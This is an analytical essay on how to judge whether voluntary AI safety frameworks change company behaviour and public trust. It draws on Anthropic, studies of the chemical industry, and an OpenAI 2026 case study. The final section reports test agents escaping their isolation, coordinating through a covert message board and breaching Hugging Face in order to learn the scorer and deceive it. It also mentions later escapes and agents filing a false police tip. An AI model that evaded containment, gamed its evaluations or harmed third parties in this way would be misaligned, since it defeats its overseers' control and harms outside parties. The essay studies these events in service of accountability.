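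The order of events can also mislead because companies sometimes change a rule to suit a launch. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it released Claude Opus 4. A reader who saw only the final policy and the launch date would find that Anthropic had the required security in place on time, and might conclude that the policy was the reason. Any analysis of timing therefore has to use the rule as it stood before the company knew what the model could do.

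### Tracing decisions inside the company

Records and interviews can show how a particular safeguard, such as a filter, came about. Evaluators can start with the project's first written plan. If engineers had scheduled and funded the filter before anyone drafted the framework, the framework did not start the project, though it may have kept it from being cancelled later. Evaluators can then examine budget requests, objections and rejected alternatives. If a manager wanted a cheaper filter but dropped the idea because it would not satisfy the framework, that is strong evidence that the framework had an effect.

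People often cite an official policy to support something they already wanted, so mentions of the framework are weak evidence by themselves. Cases where somebody had to give up something they wanted because of the framework are more informative. For example, a large customer might ask for an exemption from the filter, and the company might refuse because of its framework even though the sales team supports the request. The evaluator should also look for similar requests that the company granted, since a few refusals chosen by the company could give a false picture.

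Public documents rarely contain this kind of detail. In their paper on the 2026 filters, Cunningham and colleagues thank Karnofsky for feedback and discussions, so the person responsible for much of the policy was in touch with the people who built the filters. But they also thank Davies, and they credit British and American government testers with attacking versions of the system. This evidence fits equally well with outside testers having driven the improvement. An embedded evaluator with access to planning documents could find out much more.

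### Whether Anthropic's policy produced its filters

The best-documented claim that a framework caused a safeguard is about these same filters. Anthropic says its policy led it to build them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks, for the uses the filters target, without something very much like the policy.

Karnofsky describes two ways this happened. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. The policy also got departments with different priorities to cooperate. After researchers train a classifier, engineers have to build it into the product and keep it fast and cheap to run. Other staff handle complaints about harmless requests that it blocks and decide which customers deserve exemptions. Partners that sell access to the models on their own platforms have to run the same classifiers.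 If any of these people treat the work as optional, attackers may get through. According to Karnofsky, the policy gave everyone a publicly declared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments to keep them working towards it.

A report that Anthropic wrote to justify its ASL-3 safeguards similarly made them harder to weaken, although it did not forbid any particular change. When staff later proposed to change the filters or grant exemptions, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

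This account is plausible because it describes specific work that a company could easily have neglected. It also fits the AI Security Institute's finding that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on effort. If companies have been putting in too little effort, a policy that directs more of it to filters could meaningfully strengthen their safeguards.

**Security.** Karnofsky's view of the policy's effect on protection against theft is more mixed. He thinks it was good that the policy sped up Anthropic's security work, but much of that work went into a few measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's systems. These limits make it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. He worries that Anthropic neglected ordinary security, but he still considers the limits a reasonable bet and accepts that others could disagree.

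Staff also disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees who already had access to the weights. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic probably met the easier version, which excluded these employees, even without its limits on outgoing data. If he is right, compliance alone would be little evidence of what those limits achieved.

He concludes from these experiences that a framework helps a company improve when its goals are ambitious but achievable. The goals also have to be worth achieving, since a strict target can draw effort away from something more useful.

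| Goal under the old policy | Karnofsky's view of the goal | What he says happened |
|---|---|---|
| Resist jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons | Ambitious, and achievable as it turned out | Much stronger resistance than Anthropic would otherwise have had |
| Prevent theft of the weights, excluding skilled insiders | Achievable but not very ambitious | Anthropic probably met it even without its limits on outgoing data |
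| Prevent theft of the weights, including skilled insiders | Ambitious but unrealistic in the time available | Confusion about whether this was the goal |
| Protect the most capable future models from state-backed attackers | Far from achievable without pausing or something close to it | Little urgency, and pressure to judge that models were below the threshold |

The table compares goals within one company, so it has some of the strengths of comparing covered and uncovered risks. Anthropic's general concern about safety applied to all four goals, yet the results differed. That is hard to explain if the policy only described what the company would have done anyway. However, Karnofsky derived his condition from these cases, so they are not an independent test of it.

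Anthropic's newer safety goals offer a better test, because the company chose them with this condition in mind. It met its goal for automated jailbreak testing about three months before the deadline. This could mean that people worked faster because of the goal or that the goal was too easy. Engineers' estimates from when Anthropic set the goal would help to distinguish these explanations.

The February rewrite, in which Anthropic removed the threat of a pause, allows another test. If Karnofsky is right that most of the old policy's effect came from its public goals, work on safeguards should have continued at a similar pace afterward. A marked slowdown on comparable projects would suggest that the threat had mattered more than he believes.

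Karnofsky worked on this kind of policy from the start and joined Anthropic in January 2025 mainly to work on its version, so he was in a good position to see what changed people's minds. But he has an interest in finding that the idea worked, and like everyone else, he could not observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy. People who have spent years on a project may easily underestimate how much would have happened without them.

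His criticisms make him more credible, but less than they might seem to. People usually give more weight to admissions against the speaker's interests, but he published his account to defend the February rewrite, and both his praise and his criticisms support it. The success with filters is a reason to keep a policy, and the trouble with distant, unachievable goals is a reason to replace the old one. Anthropic's official statement adds little independent support, because it came from the same company on the same day and defended the same change.

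Better evidence could come from engineers who built the filters but did not work on the policy, especially any who opposed it, and from plans written before September 2023. Until someone collects that evidence, it is reasonable to conclude that the policy probably helped Anthropic build stronger filters and get them into its products, though how much it helped is unknown. Karnofsky's wording also leaves open whether a private rule would have done the same. He is unsure whether jailbreak resistance on these few topics was worth the energy the company put into it.

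### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have tested voluntary programmes in older industries, where far more data are available. The closest parallel is Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association adopted in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply, especially after gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The association required every member to follow ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

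The programme shared several features with AI frameworks. Its codes listed activities for companies to carry out but set no targets for reducing pollution, so each company chose its own. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. As of 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, using emissions that factories had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. The companies that joined the program were dirtier than their peers. King and Lenox had predicted this, because dirty companies gain most from the protection that membership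 gives their reputation.

They then made the same kind of comparison as in the invented example above, but with yearly rates of improvement:

| | Change in the yearly rate of emissions reduction, 1990–96 compared with 1987–89 |
|---|---|
| Companies outside the programme | 10.8 percentage points faster |
| Members | 1.7 percentage points faster |
| Difference | Members 9.1 points behind |

Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, but companies outside the programme sped up their reductions far more than members did. The fall in members' emissions is therefore not proof that the programme worked.

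The result does not prove that the programme made members worse, and King and Lenox are more confident that it brought no benefit for emissions than that it did harm. They suggest that it may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. This is another way a comparison group can benefit from a programme it never joined. In a separate analysis of 1990 to 1996, members again improved more slowly than non-members relative to their peers, but the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself.

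**Opposite results for accidents and pollution.** Later work by the economists Finger and Gamper-Rabindran shows that the answer can depend heavily on the outcome measured and the method used. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Slides on the same research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show a higher raw rate of serious accidents at programme members' plants, with 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12 at other plants.

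But members may have owned more dangerous plants. To correct for this, the economists used what statisticians call an instrument, something that made a company more likely to join but had no other effect on accidents. Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic pollution made up of certain hazardous air pollutants. Regulators were already forcing companies to reduce these, so a company with a large share could join for the good publicity and follow the programme's pollution code at little extra cost. The equipment that captures these pollutants does little to prevent falls or explosions.

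With this correction, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the programme prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66.

The larger figure warrants caution because it implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year without the programme, almost four times the rate at other plants. It is also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Matching has a weakness too, since it corrects only for differences that researchers can measure. Both methods suggest that the programme reduced accidents, but the size of the estimated benefit depends heavily on the assumptions.

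The same two economists found the reverse for pollution. Using instruments and data on 3,278 plants over the same years, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. That is a large increase, given that average pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year.

In their slides, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast by costs and benefits. Preventing accidents saves a company money on insurance and legal claims, and workers have an interest in their own safety. Managers can often improve safety by paying closer attention. Reducing pollution, however, may require new equipment, and cutting releases that no law restricts may bring little profit. The programme seems to have worked where companies already had good reasons to act and needed encouragement.

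**Fading effects and outside checks.** The benefit for accidents may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, used a similar model for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that either the early gains had run out or the rest of the industry had caught up. From 2005, the association required members to get independent certification. Li and colleagues found that this brought no significant further fall in accidents, but they cite other research in which members' pollution fell after the change. Outside checks may therefore help most with promises that a company would otherwise have little reason to keep.

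Studies of other voluntary programmes have also produced mixed results. Li and colleagues list several studies that found that 33/50, a US Environmental Protection Agency programme, reduced toxic pollution, and others that found no effect. Evaluators should be wary of claims that rest on a single favourable study of a voluntary programme.

A programme may also benefit its members by protecting their reputations, even if it does not change how much they pollute. Before the chemical industry set up Responsible Care, an accident at one company could damage the reputations of others. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this shared damage increased after a major crisis and decreased once the programme was in place.

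### What carries over to AI

In the chemical industry, the raw figures made the programme appear to increase accidents, and members' falling emissions could have made it appear to reduce pollution. Both impressions changed once researchers used a comparison group and accounted for which firms had joined. Before-and-after figures alone are therefore weak evidence of an AI framework's effect.

The pattern of results probably carries over to AI. Responsible Care seems to have done better at reducing accidents, which was relatively cheap and in members' interests, than at reducing pollution. Karnofsky reports something similar at Anthropic, where the policy worked well for filters that the company could build at reasonable cost and badly for security that might have required a pause. The two cases are very different, and his account is only testimony, but together they suggest that voluntary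 frameworks are more likely to speed up affordable safeguards than to produce very expensive ones. An evaluator should therefore assess each safeguard separately, including what it cost the company.

Evidence from other industries about which companies join voluntary programmes does not easily apply to AI. Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whereas some of the first AI companies to publish frameworks may have been unusually concerned about safety. Simply comparing companies that joined with those that didn't would make Responsible Care look less effective than it was, and could make AI frameworks look more effective than they are.

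Industry programmes also differ in how much outside pressure they face. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports Andrew King's finding that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on clear, impartial checks. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a programme run by American nuclear power operators, which Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear programme involved few companies, regulation limited the competition between them, and a government regulator could shut a plant down. AI also has few leading companies, but they compete fiercely. New state laws put some regulatory pressure on them, so findings about Responsible Care, which had no penalties, may understate what AI frameworks can achieve from now on.

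The largest difference is in the data. Chemical plants had to report their emissions every year in a common format, whether or not their owners had joined. That gave King and Lenox thousands of facilities to compare, and they warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies choose their own tests and change them often, and their models may last only months. If a law required every developer to have the same outside team attack its systems each year and publish the results, researchers could compare companies and risks over time. But they would still have only about a dozen companies to study and no record of the years before frameworks existed.

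## Testing whether outsiders are persuaded, and whether they should be

It is easier to measure whether a framework persuades outsiders than whether it improves safety, because researchers can ask people what they think and compare the text of a law with earlier frameworks. But the public, rival companies and lawmakers may react differently to the same framework, so each group needs a separate measure. Outsiders may also trust a company more than it deserves because of its framework.

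### The public and customers

Most Americans do not trust AI companies to look after safety on their own. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Eighty-six per cent would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

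The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) asked more directly about self-regulation. Nearly seven in ten of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, including 61 per cent of Republicans and 82 per cent of Democrats, said the US government should do more to regulate AI, rather than the companies regulating themselves. The poll covers only one state, and its wording sets government against companies, although some people want both. Julie Durham, a Republican who jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend, told the paper that both should be accountable. A product's popularity is therefore a poor measure of trust, because people can like a product and still want its maker held accountable.

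These polls show how much people trust AI companies, but not whether frameworks changed that. Probably few respondents have read one. The pollsters also interviewed people soon after companies disclosed attacks by their own AI agents, so trust might have been even lower without frameworks.

A pollster could separate these effects with an experiment that shows half the respondents a fair summary of a company's framework, shows the other half nothing, and asks everyone the same question about trust. With 1,000 respondents, a difference of less than about five percentage points could easily be chance, so detecting a small effect would require a larger poll.

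Customers' buying decisions are better evidence of persuasion than their opinions. A framework has persuaded a bank if the bank drops some of its own safety checks after reading it, but not if the bank runs the same checks as before. An evaluator can also look for contracts that require a supplier to keep its framework in force. Another test is whether customers asked for new terms or left after Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, since those who had relied on the commitment had reason to do so. Total sales don't show whether customers were persuaded, because they depend far more on price and on what the models can do.

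### Other companies

OpenAI published a framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one five months after that. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy. The order of events fits that claim, but METR had proposed the idea in 2023, so the later companies may have been following METR rather than Anthropic.

The next large group of frameworks is weaker evidence of persuasion. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 as releasing theirs around the Paris summit in February 2025. All five had promised in Seoul to publish one by then, so the deadline explains the timing better than admiration for Anthropic's policy does. Early frameworks may still have influenced these companies indirectly by giving governments a model for what to ask them to sign.

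Counting frameworks also gives a thin document the same weight as a thorough one. Copied safeguards are better evidence, because a company that runs a filter on its customers' conversations has to pay for the computing and deal with complaints. Anthropic says some companies have introduced biological weapons filters similar to its own. To check whether they copied Anthropic, an evaluator would compare the dates and designs and ask the engineers where they got the idea.

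Companies can also copy one another in weakening their commitments. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others don't. If rivals weakened their promises to halt development after Anthropic removed its pause commitment, that would also be evidence of Anthropic's influence. A fair measure of influence therefore includes the commitments other companies drop as well as those they adopt.

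Anthropic also wanted its capability thresholds to create agreement about risk, but it admits that this mostly did not happen, "although there was some of this effect". The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get clearer evidence on biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Other companies therefore adopted frameworks and some of the filters without agreeing on when a model becomes dangerous.

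### Lawmakers

The clearest sign that frameworks influenced lawmakers is that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all call for developers to write one, which companies were already doing voluntarily. The two state laws made writing and publishing a framework a requirement backed by penalties. However, they did not adopt any company's thresholds or the safeguards attached to them, so developers can still choose their own.

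Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform all three. This is plausible, but similar provisions do not prove it, since legislators could have taken the idea from METR or the Seoul commitments. Early drafts, testimony and interviews with legislative staff would help settle this. Legislative proposals have also influenced company policy. Anthropic says its newer practice of publishing nonbinding safety goals borrows from the transparency approach it had promoted for legislation.

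The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties in Congress now support bills to make frameworks compulsory for frontier developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills that go further. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get official approval before releasing an advanced model.

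A legislator can think frameworks are useful enough to require and still not trust companies to decide when a model is safe. An evaluator who records only that a law mentions frameworks would miss this distrust.

### How far a published framework should change a belief

To judge whether confidence is deserved, an outsider has to ask how often careless companies would produce the same evidence. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

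P(careful | evidence) = P(evidence | careful) × P(careful) ÷ P(evidence)

The left side is the chance that a company is careful, given the evidence. Suppose a careful company is one that would keep its safety promises even when doing so was expensive, and that 30 per cent of companies are careful. Careful companies publish a framework 95 per cent of the time and careless ones 80 per cent. An independent review passes 90 per cent of careful companies and 20 per cent of careless ones. All these numbers are invented. Among 1,000 companies, the results would be:

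| Evidence | Careful companies (300) | Careless companies (700) | Chance that a company with this evidence is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a framework | 285 | 560 | 285 of 845, or 34% |
| Publishes none | 15 | 140 | 15 of 155, or 10% |
| Passes the review | 270 | 140 | 270 of 410, or 66% |
| Fails the review | 30 | 560 | 30 of 590, or 5% |

Publishing a framework raises the estimate by only four points, because most careless companies publish one too. Passing the review more than doubles it, to 66 per cent. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the careful companies' rate to the careless companies' rate, which is about 1.2 for publication and 4.5 for the review. A much stricter review that passed 45 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones would also raise the estimate to 66 per cent, because the ratio would be the same.

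The table also shows that a missing framework can be more informative than a published one. Failing to publish lowers the estimate from 30 to 10 per cent, so outsiders can reasonably treat a framework as a minimum requirement and be suspicious of a company without one.

If the law requires every company to publish a framework, careful and careless companies publish at the same rate, so publication leaves the estimate at 30 per cent. Readers can still learn something from the framework's content, especially if a company makes precise promises that the law does not require.

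The starting estimate matters too. Someone who thinks only 5 per cent of companies are careful should put the chance that a particular company is careful at about 19 per cent after it passes the review. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same favourable report and disagree about whether to trust the company.

A review loses much of its value if careless companies can choose lenient reviewers. If 70 per cent of careless companies passed, a pass would raise the estimated chance that a company is careful from 30 to only about 36 per cent. Trying several reviewers also helps a careless company. If it could hire up to three, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing it, and publish only a favourable result, it would have about a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one pass. If careful companies could do the same, a published pass would mean a 47 per cent chance that the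 company was careful, compared with 66 per cent for a single review.

This is a practical concern for the Joint Commitment, the accord six AI companies signed in September 2026, because it lets each company choose its auditor. National Law Review calls independent auditing the accord's most interesting feature, on the principle that managers should not be the only people judging their own controls. The principle is sound, but readers of an audit also need to know how many auditors the company approached and whether it kept any results private.

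### Costly signals

Economists call an action a costly signal if it reveals something about a person or company because others would find it too expensive to imitate. The action has to cost more for those who lack the quality it is meant to show. Spending $50 million on a safety conference would show only that a company was rich, because a careless company could buy the same conference for the same price.

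An independent review is different because a careless company is more likely to fail it. Suppose a company gains $100 million in business if it passes a published review and loses $200 million if it fails. The review itself costs $5 million, and the chances of passing are the same as before:

- **Careful company:** 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 − 5 = a gain of $65 million on average.
- **Careless company:** 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 200 − 5 = a loss of $145 million on average.

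Only careful companies would volunteer for this review, so outsiders could learn something from a company's decision to take part before they saw any result. But suppose customers gave $100 million in business to any company with a framework, and writing one cost $1 million. Careful and careless companies would both gain $99 million by writing one, so customers would learn almost nothing from the fact that a company had a framework.

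By this standard, the Joint Commitment was a weak signal because it was easy to sign. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form, or had already promised to. The newsletter AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds that the accord commits the signatories to less than the binding federal oversight they had publicly called for that same month.

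A promise that is easy to make can be more informative if the company faces penalties for breaking it. Besides possible action by the Federal Trade Commission, Wildeford points to negligence lawsuits, in which courts often compare a company's conduct with what similar companies do. If most developers adopt a safeguard, a company without it may have more trouble defending itself in court. But both penalties are uncertain, and the Cato Institute says it is unclear who would decide whether a company's controls were "robust".

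Anthropic's agreement with METR is a more credible signal than its signature on the accord, because METR can publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval. A company with serious problems to hide would risk much more by accepting those terms.

### Whether self-regulation delays law

Critics worry that voluntary frameworks give politicians a reason not to legislate. Events on the day of the accord seem to support this concern. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' "statement of principles" and did not commit to any legislation. President Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when asked why people should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves.

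The same day, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board to set enforceable standards and given it access to new models at least 45 days before release. Senator Ted Cruz objected. Brian Schatz, one of the bill's sponsors, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

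This does not show that the accord stopped the bill. Cruz had other objections. He said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that federal standards also had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that he was working on his own bill. Two weeks before the accord, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described "political intransigence" in Washington in response to the industry's warnings. The House was in recess until November. Congress would probably have passed nothing that week anyway, though the accord gave Johnson something to offer in place of a law.

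Defenders reply that voluntary frameworks supply the content of later laws. Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before regulators required similar ones. Trying a practice voluntarily can show legislators that it works and is unlikely to backfire. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Senator Thom Tillis saw the White House meeting as the start of a process that could show legislators which self-imposed rules companies could work with.

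The laws in California and New York support this reply. Both states passed them after the leading companies had published frameworks, so the frameworks did not prevent legislation there, and legislators used the idea of a framework. Congress had the same frameworks and passed no comparable law. Federal politics, including the administration's opposition to state AI laws, explains that difference better than the frameworks do.

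But a framework could supply the content of a law and still delay it. Delay matters more for AI than it did for aviation, which had decades to develop its standards. David Robinson, who recently left a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, said in an Associated Press report carried by KSL that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart. At that pace, a company could release several new models during a delay of a few months.

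Companies that supply a law's content may write it to suit themselves. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the accord into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new internal teams and audits. The Cato Institute, which supports the accord, also worries that smaller companies had no say in it. Legislators therefore have reason to treat a voluntary framework as a first draft and to ask companies that did not write it what should change.

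Events since September suggest that the accord has not ended interest in legislation. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. All three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would leave stronger state laws in place. Crowell & Moring still consider the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain, because Trump remains president. Nobody can yet tell whether the accord will delay a law that would otherwise have passed.

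Looking at how companies and politicians use a framework can help an evaluator tell whether it delays legislation or contributes to it. If a company's lobbyists cite the framework as a reason to reject a bill, or legislators drop a proposal because companies have promised to do the same thing, the framework is helping to delay legislation. If a bill's drafters copy its provisions and add penalties, it is supplying the bill's content. The evaluator should look for both, since a company's framework may do one in California and the other in Washington.

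It also helps to ask what a law would add. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. A voluntary framework can meet the first condition if the company publishes enough, but it doesn't give outsiders the powers that the other two require. A company may therefore deserve some confidence and still need regulating.

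### When confidence should fall

A framework sometimes works by making people less confident. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it can no longer argue strongly that its models pose a low biological risk, so anyone who had assumed the risk was low should now worry more. An evaluator who measured persuasion only by how much people trusted the company would count this honest disclosure as a failure and would have given the company a better score for keeping quiet.

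A better measure than trust is how closely people's beliefs match the evidence. Suppose customers of two companies believe that their company's filter stops 90 per cent of attacks, but each filter actually stops 60 per cent. The first company publishes its test results, and its customers' estimate falls to 65 per cent. The second publishes nothing, and its customers still believe 90 per cent. The second company has kept more trust, but the first company's customers are wrong by five percentage points instead of 30, and they can add protections of their own.

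Disclosing a problem can even be a reason to think better of a company. To extend the invented example, suppose that in a given year 20 per cent of careful companies and 50 per cent of careless ones have a serious problem, and that careful companies disclose such problems 80 per cent of the time and careless ones 20 per cent. Then 16 per cent of careful companies and 10 per cent of careless ones disclose a problem, so a disclosure raises the chance that the company is careful from 30 to about 41 per cent. If an outsider instead uncovers a problem that the company had hidden, the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

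These numbers assume that the company could have stayed silent. In October 2026, according to KSL, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. The White House responded that notification was "not optional". If the government enforces that rule, disclosures will reveal less about a company's character, because careless companies will have to make them too. The public would still be better off, since it would hear about more of the problems.

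A general warning that AI is dangerous can benefit the company that gives it by making the company look both powerful and responsible. KSL reports that critics saw the September calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slowdown as a way to win over investors before the companies went public. Admitting a specific failure, such as a false police tip or a filter that stops only 60 per cent of attacks, brings much less of that benefit and gives outsiders something to check.

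## One framework under all three tests: OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Over the next three months, OpenAI paused training twice, declared a model called Astra dangerous enough for the top level of its Preparedness Framework, released it with restrictions, and shelved its successor. The company published dated accounts of much of this and let outsiders investigate part of it, so an evaluator has unusually good evidence for all three tests.

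### What the framework required

The version in force was the second, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI defines severe harm in it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for cyber ability:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| The model can | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |
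| During development | Security controls at the High standard | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Inside the company | Safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

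OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published this version, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

The framework also has a testing rule that became important in July. Staff should measure a model's full ability using a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, because an attacker might get past the refusals. The framework lists workload isolation among its general security controls for High models, but it has no specific rule for containing such a version during a test.

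### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack began during ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it ran the test without the filters it uses on its products. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale with safeguards, and an unreleased research model, which did most of the damage. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

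Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had turned a shared software service into a message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

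Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is trying to tamper with the scoring.

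OpenAI had several warnings:

- **26 May:** agents in training reached the internet through the shared service. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it was not supposed to have.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
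- **5 July:** after the service crashed, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaw, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

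### Two pauses, a restricted release and a shelved model

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which had not been involved in the attack. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. It disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

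On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. In the same announcement, it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Only a small group of testers would initially get access to the model's advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

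The second pause followed another escape on 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a mistake in network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

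OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. On 29 September it instead published guidelines for reinforcement learning, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and saying it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by that date.

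### Was the framework followed?

Public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI followed the two rules that mattered most. It is fairly clear that the incidents were the main reason for the two pauses.

Six of the framework's statements bear on these events:

| Statement in the framework | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold | OpenAI tightened controls on Astra more than three weeks before designating it | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
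| Have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a High cyber model | OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, with reduced safeguards | Not shown; broken if the test counts as deployment |
| Halt development of a Critical model until a Critical standard exists | Some Astra training continued in August | Not shown |
| Review the framework at least once a year | A review was due by April 2026, and OpenAI's posts on these events do not mention one | Not shown |
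| "Sufficiently minimize" risk before release | The framework gives no measure | Untestable |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI only "expected" to do this, and apparently did not | Untestable |

Four of these promises could be broken and had come due. OpenAI kept one, and the other three are unclear, so its adherence rate is between 25 and 100 per cent. That range is nearly useless as a measurement, but the three unclear promises show an evaluator which records to ask for.

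The second row depends on whether a test can count as a deployment, and there is a good case that this one does. ExploitGym launched tens of thousands of agents, and the framework covers important agents "deployed only internally". The framework also describes the relevant danger as models that get round sandboxes and monitoring, which happened here.

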